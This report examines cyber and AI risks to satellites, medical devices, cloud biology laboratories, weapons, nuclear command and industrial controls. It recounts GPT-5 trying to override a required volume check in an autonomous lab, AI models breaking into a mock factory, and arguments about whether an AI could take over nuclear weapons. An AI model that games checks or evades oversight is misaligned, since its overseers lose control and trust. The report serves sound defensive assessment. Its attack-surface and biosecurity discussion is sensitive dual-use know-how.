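On 24 February 2022, about an hour before Russian troops invaded Ukraine, attackers disabled tens of thousands of satellite modems across Europe. The modems used KA-SAT, a broadband satellite owned by the American company Viasat. The attackers entered the ground network through a misconfigured remote-access device and reached the part that managed customers' modems. From there, they sent commands to many modems at once, overwriting data the modems needed to connect.

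The satellite and the ground stations' radio equipment kept working. Viasat said the attack affected one consumer-oriented part of the network, and that aircraft and government customers it served directly kept their connections. Customers whose modems couldn't connect lost service, and Viasat shipped nearly 30,000 replacement modems over the following weeks. The European Union, the United States and Britain blamed Russia.

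The effect on Ukraine's defence is uncertain. A senior Ukrainian cyber official first described a huge loss of communications, but later said the military had used the satellite service only as a backup.

The best-documented effect on physical infrastructure was in Germany and its neighbours, where about 5,800 wind turbines with a combined capacity of 11 GW lost remote monitoring and control. They kept generating because their own controllers could run them without the link, as the PLC on the water tank would. Technicians took weeks to restore the connections, and until then a fault that needed a remote reset would have required a site visit.

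The design of the turbines limited the harm. If they had been built to shut down when the link failed, and had been running at 30% of capacity, the grid would have lost 3.3 GW, slightly more than the reserves could cover in the illustrative power system described earlier. An assessor should therefore ask what each machine does when it loses its satellite link, and how long it can safely keep doing so.

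### What depends on satellite time

Many systems that never move also rely on navigation satellites, because the satellites provide very accurate time. Neighbouring mobile phone masts, for example, may send and receive on the same frequency, all switching between the two at the same moment. If their clocks drift apart, one mast transmits while the next is receiving. Power companies compare the timing of the current at distant points on the grid, and financial firms have to record the order of their trades. Some digital and emergency radio networks also need several transmitters to send the same signal at the same moment.

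When the satellite signal fails, a site relies on its own clock. How long that lasts depends on how much error the system can tolerate and how quickly the clock drifts:

time available = tolerated error ÷ drift rate

A good quartz clock might drift by one part in 10 billion, a rubidium clock by one part in 100 billion, and a caesium clock by one part in a trillion. International telecommunications standards limit the timing error in the mobile networks described above to 1.5 microseconds (millionths of a second). A timing error of about 30 microseconds uses up the usual allowance for measurements that compare points on the electricity grid. European rules require high-frequency traders to keep their clocks accurate to within 100 microseconds.

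| Use | Tolerated error | Quartz | Rubidium | Caesium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mobile networks sharing one frequency | 1.5 microseconds | 4 hours | 42 hours | 17 days |
| Comparing points on the grid | About 30 microseconds | 3.5 days | 5 weeks | Nearly a year |
| High-frequency trading | 100 microseconds | 12 days | 4 months | 3 years |

These times hold only for a clock that starts exactly right and drifts steadily. Temperature and age also affect real clocks, and a mobile operator has to share its 1.5 microseconds among all the equipment in the chain, so the true times will often be shorter. The estimates still show why the same jammer could cause trouble for a phone network by the afternoon but leave a trading firm unaffected for a week.

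A backup clock works well against jamming because the receiver can detect that the signal has gone. Spoofing is harder to handle, since the receiver may keep correcting the backup clock to match a false time. Something similar happened by accident in January 2016, when some GPS satellites broadcast a time that was wrong by 13 microseconds while the US Air Force was retiring another satellite. The error set off hours of alarms at telecommunications companies and interrupted some digital radio in Britain. To withstand a false signal, a site has to compare it with a source that doesn't come from the same satellites, such as a time signal delivered by cable, and stop following the satellites when the two disagree.

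## Assessing medical devices and biological laboratories

A false command to a medical device may act on the patient directly, whereas a false instruction to an aircraft has to get past a pilot. A pacemaker sends electrical pulses to the heart and an infusion pump pushes a drug into a vein, often while nobody is watching. But each device treats only one patient, so to hurt many people an attacker would have to reach many devices or something they all depend on.

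| Equipment | Where a harmful message could come from | What it could do | What limits the harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Implants | A radio close to the patient | Change the treatment or drain the battery | Short range, authentication and limits on accepted commands |
| Bedside devices | The hospital network | Give a wrong dose or show false readings | Dose limits, alarms and staff who look at the patient |
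| Hospital computers | The internet or a supplier's network | Delay tests, operations and emergency care | Paper procedures and help from other hospitals |

### Implants and the 2017 pacemaker recall

A harmful message to an implant has to come from within radio range, pass the implant's check on the sender, and contain a command the implant will carry out. CISA's *Abbott Laboratories’ Accent/Anthem, Accent MRI, Assurity/Allure, and Assurity MRI Pacemaker Vulnerabilities* (2017) reported that a nearby attacker could bypass the check on the sender in pacemakers from St. Jude Medical, which Abbott had bought, and issue commands. The attack would take considerable skill, but researchers had publicly demonstrated that it was possible.

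The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, announced a recall that August. FDA's *Firmware Update to Address Cybersecurity Vulnerabilities* (2017) warned that an attacker could make the pacemaker pace wrongly or run down its battery, though there were no known reports of harm. The recall covered 465,000 implanted devices in the United States and consisted of a software update. After the update, the pacemaker required authorisation from any equipment that contacted it and accepted a more limited set of commands by radio.

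Patients had to visit a clinic for the update, which took about three minutes. The pacemaker kept the heart beating in a backup mode during that time, but the update carried a small risk. In the manufacturer's earlier updates, 0.003% of devices had stopped working completely and 0.023% had lost their settings. At those rates, updating all 465,000 pacemakers would have disabled about 14 and wiped the settings of about 107.

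The 0.003% rate is about 1 in 33,000. If a failed update were as bad as a harmful attack, a patient would benefit from the update only if the chance of such an attack over the pacemaker's remaining life were higher than that. Nobody knew the chance of an attack. A failure in a clinic is easier to treat than one at home, which favours the update. The FDA left the decision to doctors and patients, and advised against removing the pacemakers as a precaution.

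An implant's short wireless range protects the patient less when a networked transmitter sits beside the bed. Some patients have a home unit that reads the implant and reports to the clinic, and the updated pacemakers accepted this unit as authorised equipment. An assessor should find out whether the home unit can also change the implant's settings. If it can, an intruder who controlled the unit remotely might be able to change them without being near the patient.

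### Dose limits and false readings at the bedside

Many infusion pumps hold a drug library, a list of permitted doses for each drug. A nurse who enters a dose above a "soft" limit must confirm it, and the pump won't accept a dose above a "hard" limit. Hospitals use these limits mainly to catch typing errors. The limits stop an intruder only if the intruder can't change the library, which hospitals often update over the network. An intruder can't use the network to increase the amount of drug in the bag or syringe, but for some drugs that amount is already dangerous.

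FDA's *Cybersecurity*, a page that collects the agency's alerts, records that in 2015 the manufacturer Hospira and an independent researcher confirmed that one of Hospira's infusion pump systems could be accessed remotely through a hospital's network. A 2022 alert concerned insulin pumps that patients wear. An attacker could make one deliver too much or too little insulin, but would have to be nearby while the patient was pairing the pump with another device. The hospital pump was the more serious exposure because an intruder could try to reach it from another country.

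Staff act on what a bedside monitor shows, although the monitor itself delivers no treatment. In January 2025, CISA and FDA warned about the CMS8000, a monitor from the Chinese manufacturer Contec that displays heartbeat, blood pressure and other vital signs. CISA concluded in *Contec CMS8000 Contains a Backdoor* (2025) that an outsider might be able to alter the device remotely, and that a malfunctioning monitor could lead staff to respond wrongly. The risk is similar to that of a screen showing a false water tank level. A nurse can provide an independent check by noticing that the patient's appearance doesn't match the readings.

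According to the FDA's *Cybersecurity Vulnerabilities with Certain Patient Monitors from Contec and Epsimed* (2025), an attacker could exploit all the vulnerable monitors on one network at once. This common-cause failure removes much of the protection that comes from each device serving one patient. The monitors also began sending patient data outside the hospital once connected to the internet. Resellers may sell the same monitor under other names, so a hospital that searches its inventory for "Contec" could miss some.

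Contec released a patch in July 2025 that removes the monitor's networking. This prevents attacks over the network, but staff then have to be in the room to see the readings. On a ward where one nurse watches a dozen patients from a central screen, disconnecting the monitors could cause more harm than the flaw unless the hospital adds staff or buys replacements.

### Flaws without recorded victims

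The FDA page lists 18 alerts from 2013 to January 2025, covering pacemakers, insulin pumps, infusion pumps, monitors and software that many manufacturers share. The FDA says it knows of no injuries or deaths from cybersecurity incidents in these cases, and of no device in clinical use that anyone deliberately targeted.

This is decent evidence that such attacks are rare, but hospitals could easily miss an attack on a single patient. Patients on infusion pumps are often very ill already, so a doctor has little reason to suspect the pump's network connection when a patient dies. The device may also keep too few records to show who changed a setting. Harm to forty patients on the same ward would be much harder to overlook.

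### When a hospital loses its computers

Harm from attacks on ordinary hospital computers is much better documented than harm from attacks on medical devices. In May 2017, the WannaCry ransomware, which wasn't aimed at hospitals in particular, spread around the world through computers that lacked a recent security update. It disrupted about a third of England's hospital trusts, the organisations that run National Health Service (NHS) hospitals. They cancelled an estimated 19,000 appointments, and some sent emergency patients elsewhere. WannaCry also infected some scanners and other diagnostic equipment because they ran the same operating system as office computers.

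On 3 June 2024, ransomware hit Synnovis, which runs blood tests and other pathology services for hospitals and family doctors in south-east London. NHS England's *Latest media statement on Synnovis cyber-attack* reports that the two worst-affected trusts postponed 10,152 outpatient appointments and 1,710 planned procedures. The trusts also couldn't match donated blood to patients in the usual way, so they had to use O-type blood, which most people can receive but other emergencies also need.

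One patient died unexpectedly during the disruption. BBC's *Ransomware attack contributed to patient's death* reports that King's College Hospital NHS Foundation Trust confirmed the death and said several factors had contributed to it. The only factor it named was "a long wait for a blood test result due to the cyber-attack", according to The Record's *Ransomware attack contributed to patient’s death, says Britain’s NHS*. The trust withheld the other factors to protect the patient's confidentiality. No public evidence shows that the patient would have lived if the result had come on time.

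For most hospitals, an AI-assisted attack that stops blood tests is a more urgent concern than one that reprograms a pacemaker. Encrypting a laboratory's computers takes no medical knowledge, while killing a patient through a pump requires knowing the drug, the dose and what the staff will notice. Hospital computer systems also resemble the office networks that AI agents have broken into in tests. An assessor can ask how long the emergency department could work without its usual laboratory, and whether the backup laboratory uses the same supplier.

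### New rules and old devices

Since 29 March 2023, US law has set security requirements for new "cyber devices", roughly those that contain software, can connect to the internet and could be open to attack. Under the U.S. Code, a company seeking approval must give FDA a plan for finding and fixing flaws after the device goes on sale. It must design and maintain the device to give reasonable assurance that it is secure, and supply updates, with urgent ones for critical flaws. It must also provide a software bill of materials, a list of the device's software components that helps owners check whether a newly discovered flaw affects it. FDA issued its current guidance on these duties on 3 February 2026, according to 24x7's *FDA Updates Medical Device Cybersecurity Guidance*.

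The law doesn't cover applications made before that date. FDA's *Cybersecurity in Medical Devices Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)* explains that an older device comes under the new rules only if the manufacturer makes a change that needs a new review. A hospital could therefore buy a new pump in 2026 whose design FDA approved in 2015, so the application date is more useful to an assessor than the purchase date.

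Old devices also stay in use because they still work. Englert, writing in a trade magazine for hospital technicians, says the Contec monitor came on the market around 2005, so some of its design decisions were about twenty years old when the warnings came out. Replacing a few hundred monitors costs money that a hospital could spend on staff, and replacing an implant means surgery. A hospital that keeps an old device can put it on a separate network or disconnect it, as long as staff can still do their work.

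### What outsiders can order or run in a laboratory

Biological laboratories raise a different problem because some sell remote access as a service. OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) describes a cloud laboratory as an automated laboratory that customers run through software, while robots carry out the experiments and return data. A water company can disconnect a pump from the internet, but a cloud laboratory needs its connection to serve customers. It has to protect itself by controlling who may send instructions and which instructions the robots will carry out.

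Companies that make DNA to order offer another way to turn a computer file into something physical. The customer sends a sequence, and the company makes and ships the DNA. An experiment also needs other things, including someone with the skills to use the DNA.

Attackers can also reach ordinary laboratories through their instruments. In 2022, the FDA warned that a flaw in several Illumina DNA sequencer models could put patients' results and the laboratory's network at risk. A false result could mislead a doctor, as a false reading on a patient monitor could.

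Building controls matter most in laboratories that handle dangerous material. Their ventilation keeps the air pressure inside lower than outside, so air leaks in rather than out. An intruder who stopped the fans could remove this protection, but would not release anything still in a sealed container or cabinet. An assessor should check whether an independent alarm tells staff that the airflow has failed, and whether they can stop work safely without the building's computers. The same controls may run the freezers, and an attack is more likely to destroy years of stored samples than to release dangerous material.

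### An AI model in charge of experiments

The clearest public example of an AI system directing laboratory work comes from OpenAI and Ginkgo Bioworks, an American biotechnology company. *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, by Smith, Wong and colleagues, describes connecting OpenAI's GPT-5 to Ginkgo's cloud laboratory in Boston. The project had the harmless goal of finding a cheaper mixture of ingredients for making a standard test protein. GPT-5 designed a batch of mixtures, robots prepared and measured them, and the model used the results to design the next batch. Over six rounds in six months, the laboratory tested about 36,000 mixtures.

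The best mixture made the protein for $422 a gram, 40% less than the previous best of $698. The paper had not yet been peer reviewed when Ginkgo Bioworks announced the result. Staff also contributed to the saving. Before the fourth round, they improved two of the main ingredients and gave GPT-5 internet access, analysis software and the paper that described the earlier record. Performance then jumped, but the experiment can't show how much each change contributed.

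People still did a good deal of the work:

- Ginkgo's staff wrote every protocol that told the robots how to move and measure.
- They prepared the materials, loaded them and took them away.
- When early results varied too much between identical samples, they changed the stock solutions to make the robots' measurements more reliable.
- They bought extra ingredients that GPT-5 had suggested, where suppliers sold them.
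- They retested leading mixtures by hand in small tubes, the format in which the headline saving was measured.

GPT-5's designs also had to pass a software check for available ingredients, permitted volumes and the right layout before they could run. Only two of the 480 sample plates run in the six rounds had serious design errors. In one, GPT-5 tried to override a required volume to make room for other ingredients, and the team then tightened the check. In the other, it converted units incorrectly, so every sample contained only two ingredients and produced nothing.

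These checks made sure that the robots could carry out an experiment, but were not designed to assess whether anyone should run it. A dangerous design could still have a valid format, so a cloud laboratory needs a separate check for harmful purposes.

### Do robots replace skilled hands?

Some people worry that remote laboratories will remove one of the main obstacles to biological misuse, the need for practical laboratory skill. Written instructions are easy to find, but following them also takes manual skill and the ability to notice when something has gone wrong. If an AI can plan the work and a robot can do it, a person with neither ability might need only an account and some money. This obstacle matters a great deal because arguments that AI could cause human extinction often rely on an engineered pathogen.

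Laboratories and DNA companies can check their customers by asking for an institution, a named scientist and a reason for the work, and refusing anyone who can't give them. But they usually do this when a customer opens an account. Somebody who later steals a scientist's login, or an AI agent that already has access to it, would look like the approved customer.

DNA companies can also screen orders by comparing each requested sequence with a list of potentially dangerous ones. A match goes to a specialist, who decides whether the customer has a good reason for ordering it. Screening doesn't depend on who is logged in, so it can catch some orders that customer checks miss. However, it is only as good as the list, and it works only at companies that do it. Each company sees only its own orders unless suppliers share information about suspicious ones.

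The third protection is for a qualified person to review the work before the robots start. The OpenAI and Ginkgo experiment went through 36,000 mixtures in six months, so a reviewer would have had to approve about 200 a day. That isn't realistic, but the robots' protocols and the list of available ingredients changed much less often. A laboratory could have a specialist approve those and the project's purpose, then let the AI vary the details within the approved range. The specialist would also review any request for a new ingredient or protocol.

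OpenAI acknowledges that its results may have implications for biosecurity, and says that people were still needed to improve protocols and handle materials. In this experiment, those people were there to make the science work. A technician who loads trays for many customers may not know what they are for. Human steps protect against misuse only if the people doing them know enough to object and have the authority to stop the work.

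### A trial with novices

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) directly tested whether AI can give beginners laboratory skills. The researchers randomly assigned 153 people with little or no laboratory experience to two groups. One group could use the internet, and the other could also use leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI with their safety filters off. Participants had up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in a fully equipped laboratory. Staff told them what to achieve but not how to do it.

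The main test was to complete three tasks that together modelled the core of a procedure with both beneficial and harmful uses. Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) and five of the 76 with only the internet (6.6%) succeeded. AI made no detectable difference to success on this test, which surprised the people who had tried to predict the result.

| | Internet only | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| The researchers' planning assumption | 18.8% | 40.4% |
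| Average forecast by experts and skilled forecasters | 12.0% | 27.0% |
| Result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

Because so few people succeeded in either group, the trial could easily have missed a real effect. It had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of success. Other results suggest AI may have helped. When Hong and colleagues broke the tasks into smaller steps, the AI group did better on 21 of the 22 steps. Pooling all the tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. That range includes no benefit, but it makes a tenfold increase very implausible.

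The participants' experience suggests why the benefit was small. The models often gave wrong answers on one technical task, and beginners couldn't easily tell. Both groups rated YouTube as the most helpful resource, perhaps because videos can show hand technique. By the end of the trial, people who used AI thought it less helpful than they had near the start, while those without it had become more convinced that it would have helped them.

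The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by AI companies, was one of the trial's two named funders, and a reassuring result is convenient for it. But the researchers registered their main measure in advance, the staff who assessed the samples didn't know which group each sample came from, and the funders had no authority over the design.

The more serious limit is the age of the models. Most of the trial used systems from the first half of 2025, and GPT-5 became available only partway through, so the result can't show what a beginner could do with a model from late 2026. Using older models would make the task harder than it would be with newer ones. The researchers also separated and simplified some of the work, and they supplied the laboratory and materials, which an attacker would have to obtain. These choices would make the trial easier than a real attempt.

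Hong and colleagues also caution against applying their figures to AI combined with automated laboratory equipment. The beginners in their study used AI without robots, while the work that connected GPT-5 to robots also involved a team of specialists. A trial that gave beginners both AI and robots, using harmless materials, would test the concern about skilled hands much more directly. Until then, a cloud laboratory can at least test its own protections by asking a trusted outsider to submit orders its staff should refuse.

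## Assessing weapons and nuclear command

Unlike a pump or a laboratory robot, a weapon can cause a disaster while working as designed, if somebody fires it at the wrong time or at the wrong target. An assessor therefore has to examine both the weapon and everything that leads to a decision to fire it. An intruder might affect the weapon, the communications that carry orders and reports, the sensors and data that inform the decision, or the people who make it.

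False information may be easier to deliver than a launch command. The equipment or crew will reject a launch command unless it carries the right codes and arrives over a channel that few people can use. A radar can't be so selective, because its purpose is to detect objects nobody expected, and intelligence staff collect messages and pictures from sources they don't control. An attacker can give a commander false information with a decoy or a forged message, without breaking into any computer.

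False information has less predictable results for an attacker than a command sent to a weapon. A weapon that accepts a valid command will carry it out, but a commander who sees a false report may check it, wait, or draw a conclusion the attacker didn't intend.

### What testers did to American weapons

From 2012 to 2017, Pentagon test teams routinely found flaws in weapons under development that could have kept the weapons from carrying out their missions. GAO's *Weapon Systems Cybersecurity* (2018), a review of the test reports, found that the teams took control of systems with fairly simple tools and mostly went unnoticed. Poor password management and unencrypted communications were part of the reason. In one test, two people got into a weapon system within an hour and had full control within a day, according to OODA Loop (2018). Lygaas notes that one weapon did better and kept out unauthorised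 remote users, though not insiders.

Officials in charge of the weapons thought some of the tests were unrealistic because the testers received more information and access than an enemy would have. The testers and the NSA replied that this help made up for the testers having less time and money than a real enemy. The tests are therefore good evidence of what an intruder could do after getting in, but weaker evidence of how often an outsider would get in.

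GAO also warned that flaws found during development may be gone by the time a weapon enters service. But delivering a new capability takes more than 12 years on average, according to GAO's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026), which covers 104 of the Pentagon's costliest programmes. At that pace, a weapon begun in 2014, when the Pentagon was starting to tighten its cyber security rules for weapons, would be arriving only now.

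The 2026 assessment tracks whether programmes complete their main cyber security assessments before the relevant milestones. This measure does not show whether the testers broke into the systems.

GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) examines Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's May 2025 reorganisation of the office that oversees operational tests. The reorganisation cut the office from 126 authorised civilian posts to 30, according to Defense News' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight*. By February 2026, the office was overseeing only 15 of roughly 110 programmes on one fast-track route, and its staff warned that the armed services could use such routes to avoid tests required by law. With fewer people looking for flaws, finding fewer would not show that weapons had become safer.

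The public can't check much of this. The Pentagon typically classifies flaws in weapons already in service as Top Secret or higher, and GAO didn't name the weapons and kept its examples vague. An outsider can't find out which weapon the two testers took over, what "full control" let them do, or whether anyone has fixed the flaw. No public result shows how a weapon would fare against a current AI agent. Weak passwords were a large part of how AI models succeeded in Booz Allen's mock factory, which is a reason to test weapons against AI agents, but the factory result can't replace that test.

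### Drones that lose their link

Most military drones fly under remote control. The pilot sends commands over a radio or satellite link, and the drone sends back video. An enemy may be able to exploit the signal in one direction but not the other. In 2009, American forces discovered that militants in Iraq had been watching unencrypted video from American drones, but found no sign that the militants could steer the aircraft.

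Jamming a drone is usually much easier than taking control of it, because an attacker can block the link with noise on the right frequency and needs no code or password. Designers therefore have to decide in advance what the drone will do when it loses contact.

| Behaviour without a link | What jamming achieves | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Flies home | Ends the mission | False satellite navigation signals may lead it to the wrong place |
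| Circles and waits | Delays the mission until fuel runs low | It is an easy target |
| Lands | Ends the mission | The enemy may capture it |
| Continues to a preset target | Little | Nobody can call it off if civilians arrive |
| Searches for a target by itself | Little | It may choose the wrong target, and nobody can stop it |

The last two drones resist jamming because they can finish a mission without a link to their operators. Orders to attack and orders to stop both travel over that link, so if it is jammed, the drones can carry out an attack that their operators have decided to call off.

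Jamming pushes militaries towards autonomy because a drone that depends on a radio link to its pilot is useless where the link fails. In Ukraine, both sides have used drones controlled through a trailing optical fibre, which radio noise can't jam. They have also used software that keeps a drone on a target its pilot has already chosen. At 150 kilometres an hour, a drone covers the last 500 metres to its target in 12 seconds. Software that steers for those 12 seconds makes far fewer decisions than software that searches an area for half an hour, though people call both "autonomous".

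If autonomy means that nobody can reach a drone in flight, an intruder's best opportunity may be the computer that loads its software, maps and target images before take-off. One altered update could affect thousands of drones at once. The Pentagon wants to bring its scattered drone work under a single headquarters, the Autonomous Warfare Command, and have it begin initial operation by 1 October 2027 (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*). If this leads to more shared software, the Pentagon could fix a flaw in all the affected drones at once, but an attacker could also use a single flaw against more of them.

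A new Pentagon rule addresses part of this risk. Since 8 September 2026, a human has had to review and approve AI-generated changes to software functions critical to safety or security, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*.

### The American rule on human judgement

The Pentagon distinguishes three levels of autonomy in weapons, as Just Security explains. Broadly, a person chooses the targets of a semi-autonomous weapon. An operator-supervised weapon can choose its own targets, but its operator can intervene. An autonomous weapon, once activated, can select and attack targets without further human action.

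The main rule for all three is the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")*, a directive first issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. It requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and it requires rigorous, realistic testing. An official said when the revision came out that the directive does not prohibit any particular weapon, according to Breaking Defense.

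Human Rights Watch (2023) criticised the Pentagon for leaving the term "appropriate" judgement ambiguous in its directive. The term could mean approving each target, or approving a drone that will then choose targets for an hour within a marked area. The directive also excludes autonomous cyber capabilities, so it would not cover a military AI agent sent to shut down a power station, whatever the physical effect.

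The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), signed on 5 June, gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and ordered yearly reviews after that. The deadline was 3 September, but no new version appears to be public, so the 2023 text is still the best guide to the rule.

The memorandum calls for military AI to be "controllable", meaning that people can monitor it and take corrective action as needed. Nobody can monitor or correct a drone that has lost its link to its operators. The updated directive would need to specify whether limits set before take-off are enough to make such a drone controllable.

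It also orders agencies to ensure that no company or adversary can, without the government's knowledge and approval, disable or materially modify an AI system that American forces depend on. This would stop an intruder who breaks into a supplier from tampering with the system. It could also prevent the supplier from switching off a system that somebody is misusing.

The Pentagon's targeting doctrine describes a future with less human involvement. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report, covers a revision approved in April 2026 without public disclosure. According to the doctrine, a person currently initiates each action, but in future systems "AI initiates actions with human monitoring", and fully autonomous systems may become necessary. The Pentagon replied that a person is always in the loop for critical decisions and that its AI does not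 select or strike targets autonomously. Both can be true, because the reply is about current systems and the doctrine's predictions are about future ones.

The protection that human monitoring gives depends on how much time people have to check each decision. If software proposes 60 targets an hour to one officer, that officer has a minute for each. Critics at a hearing in Washington warned that AI targeting may move too fast for people to verify (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that software that combines sensor data and selects targets should count as a weapon system in its own right. An assessor has good reason to treat it that way, because an intruder who altered the software could misdirect many ordinary weapons.

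A small survey suggests that oversight of military AI is uneven. GAO questioned officials on ten projects, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). Six said their teams had identified risks in using the system in operations, four said the project's requirements did not align with the Pentagon's responsible AI guidelines, and three did not know whether anyone would monitor the system continuously after deployment. The Pentagon has more than 300 AI projects and some of these ten were at an early stage, so the survey can't show how common the problems are.

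### How a nuclear launch order works

In the United States, only the president can order the use of nuclear weapons. The president uses a code to prove their identity, and military staff then send an encoded message to the launch crews. Each crew checks it against codes locked in its own safe. At a land-based missile site, two officers in a control centre must act together, and a launch normally needs a second centre to do the same. Many weapons also have coded locks. An intruder would therefore have to defeat several checks that depend on different people and equipment. Other nuclear states have their own arrangements and often publish less about them.

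Orders can travel by separate channels, including cables, satellites and aircraft that broadcast to submarines. In October 2010, a hardware fault cut the control centres' normal contact with 50 missiles at a base in Wyoming for most of an hour. The Air Force said it could still have launched them from an aircraft. Extra channels make it harder to block a genuine order, but each one has to be protected against false orders.

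Old equipment has given some accidental protection. Until 2019, part of the American command network used eight-inch floppy disks and computers from the 1970s that had no connection to the internet. Outsiders can't easily reach such equipment, but it is also hard to maintain, and the Wyoming failure shows that it can fail without an attack.

The United States is replacing much of its nuclear force. GAO's 2026 assessment covers a new land-based missile, a new missile submarine, two nuclear cruise missiles, aircraft to relay orders to submarines, and missile-warning satellites. New weapons tend to rely more on software and networks than the ones they replace. Even if launch controls stay off the internet, an assessor will have to check software updates, maintenance computers and links to planning and warning systems, some of which also serve non-nuclear forces.

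### When the warning is wrong

On 26 September 1983, a new Soviet satellite system reported that the United States had launched a missile, followed by four more. Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer at the warning centre, had to tell his superiors whether the attack was real. He reported a false alarm. He thought a real first strike would involve far more than five missiles, and he knew the new system was unreliable. Ground radar didn't confirm the launches. The usual explanation is that the system misidentified sunlight reflected from high clouds as missile exhaust.

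Petrov could not launch anything himself, and his superiors might have rejected the warning without him, so nobody can say that he alone prevented a war. He later admitted he had not been sure. But he could doubt the warning because he understood the system's weaknesses and had other evidence to check it against.

In November 1979, data from a training exercise got into the live computers of the American warning system, and its screens showed a massive Soviet attack. Staff checked with the satellite and radar sites, which had detected nothing. An intruder who could falsify those screens would put staff in much the same position.

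Comparing sources works only if they can be wrong independently. Suppose a real surprise attack has a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening each year, and a warning system detects every attack but gives a false alarm every five years. Real alarms then average 0.001 a year and false ones 0.2, so the chance that any given alarm is real is 0.001 ÷ 0.201, or about 0.5%.

A second sensor might also detect any real attack, but wrongly confirm only 1 in 1,000 of the first system's false alarms. False alarms confirmed by both would then average 0.0002 a year, and the chance that a confirmed alarm was real would be 0.001 ÷ 0.0012, or 83%. If the same AI software interpreted both sensors, and its mistakes made the second confirm half of the first's false alarms, that chance would be only about 1%. The officer would see two sources agree in both of these illustrative cases, so an assessor has to find out what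 the sources share.

### Promises to keep people in control

In November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that people, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. This was a political statement that didn't provide for inspections or define control. It also didn't cover AI that interprets warnings or prepares options for the person deciding. A leader who accepted an AI system's advice without checking it would still formally have made the decision.

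American guidance under Biden's National Security Memorandum 25 went further, barring agencies from using AI to remove people from actions critical to informing a president's nuclear decision, as well as to carrying it out. NSPM-11 rescinded that memorandum and its guidance in June 2026. The published text of NSPM-11 does not mention nuclear weapons, but it orders a classified annex, so a similar rule may exist in secret. A defence law passed in December 2024 also states that AI should not compromise the principle of requiring positive human action to carry out a president's nuclear decision.

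Neither the United States nor China appears to have turned the 2024 statement into a detailed commitment that the other could verify. Such a commitment would be hard to verify because the relevant software is secret and a government could change it after an inspection.

### Stolen orders and mistaken ones

There is a strong case that an AI could not seize nuclear weapons through a network. An AI agent that broke into one military computer would still lack the codes, the separate channels and the cooperation of the crews. Anyone who argues that an AI could take over by launching missiles has to explain how it would get past each of these barriers. There is no public record of an outsider sending a launch order that a crew accepted. The main weakness in this argument is secrecy, because outsiders cannot check how well the safeguards work. Officials also believed that their conventional weapons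 were secure when testers were taking control of them.

The opposing argument is that an attacker, or a faulty AI, wouldn't need to get past these protections. If AI tools interpret warnings, rank the options and draft the plans, a mistake could lead the president to give a genuine order with valid codes. The protections would then pass it on, as they are designed to. Something similar happened with conventional weapons in March 2003, when an American Patriot missile system classified a British Tornado jet as an incoming missile. The Patriot crew had very little time, accepted the classification and fired, killing both airmen.

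People also make fatal mistakes when their equipment is right. In July 1988, the crew of the American warship *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people on board. Some of the crew believed the airliner was descending towards them, although the ship's system had recorded it climbing. Better software might have made the correct reading harder to miss, and a good AI warning system might catch false alarms that a tired officer would believe. Keeping AI out of warning systems altogether is therefore not clearly safer.

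Both arguments can be right, because one is about forged orders and the other is about genuine orders given for bad reasons. The second risk is harder to rule out, since codes can't show whether the person who used them was deceived. An assessor can check whether staff see sensor data that hasn't passed through the AI, and whether they have time to use it. Exercises should sometimes include an unannounced false warning from the AI, stated with high confidence, to measure how often staff reject it.

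## Deciding whether to put AI inside a control system

Owners may also choose to install AI in their control systems. Energy and water companies already use AI for predictive maintenance, monitoring, demand forecasting and help with operating decisions, according to RAND Europe's *AI monitoring and threat modelling in the UK’s critical national infrastructure*. RAND is studying this use with AISI, and says information is limited on where companies use AI and how dependent on it they are becoming. Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026), in *Load-Bearing*, expect AI to displace staff gradually, leaving fewer chances to intervene or reverse course. An owner deciding today usually still has the staff and the old controls, and can keep both until the AI has proved reliable.

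### How much the AI may change

An AI that only advises can't change the process. It reads data or documents, and a person decides what to do. By 2025, staff at Diablo Canyon, California's last operating nuclear power station, had a generative AI tool that searches technical documents but has no part in running the reactors.

Other AI systems change setpoints within limits. In some Google data centres, AI has chosen the cooling settings since 2018. The local control system checks each choice against safety limits, and operators can take back control at any time. In 2025, the Japanese manufacturer Yokogawa announced that its AI was controlling part of a Saudi Aramco gas plant through the plant's existing control system.

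An AI agent with an operator's login could issue any command the operator could, including ones nobody considered when installing it. Booz Allen's models gained nearly this much control in a mock factory, though they broke in rather than being given a login, and they needed approval for physical actions. An owner offered such an agent for a working plant should ask to see a site that already runs one and a record of the agent's mistakes there.

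A product that only gives advice when the owner buys it could also gain the ability to change controls through a later update. CISA and ASD's ACSC expect more devices with built-in AI that can modify controls. An assessor should check what the AI's account can write to instead of relying on the vendor's description.

### Measured benefits

Google reported in 2016 that following its AI's advice had cut data centre cooling energy by up to 40%. The automatic version later saved about 30% on average. Live trials at two other sites saved about 9% and 13%. Those figures are probably a safer guide for an ordinary building, because data centres have unusually good sensors. Yokogawa reported that the Aramco plant used 10% to 15% less steam and treatment chemical, and about 5% less electricity. These are the companies' own figures, but operators can check such savings with a meter.

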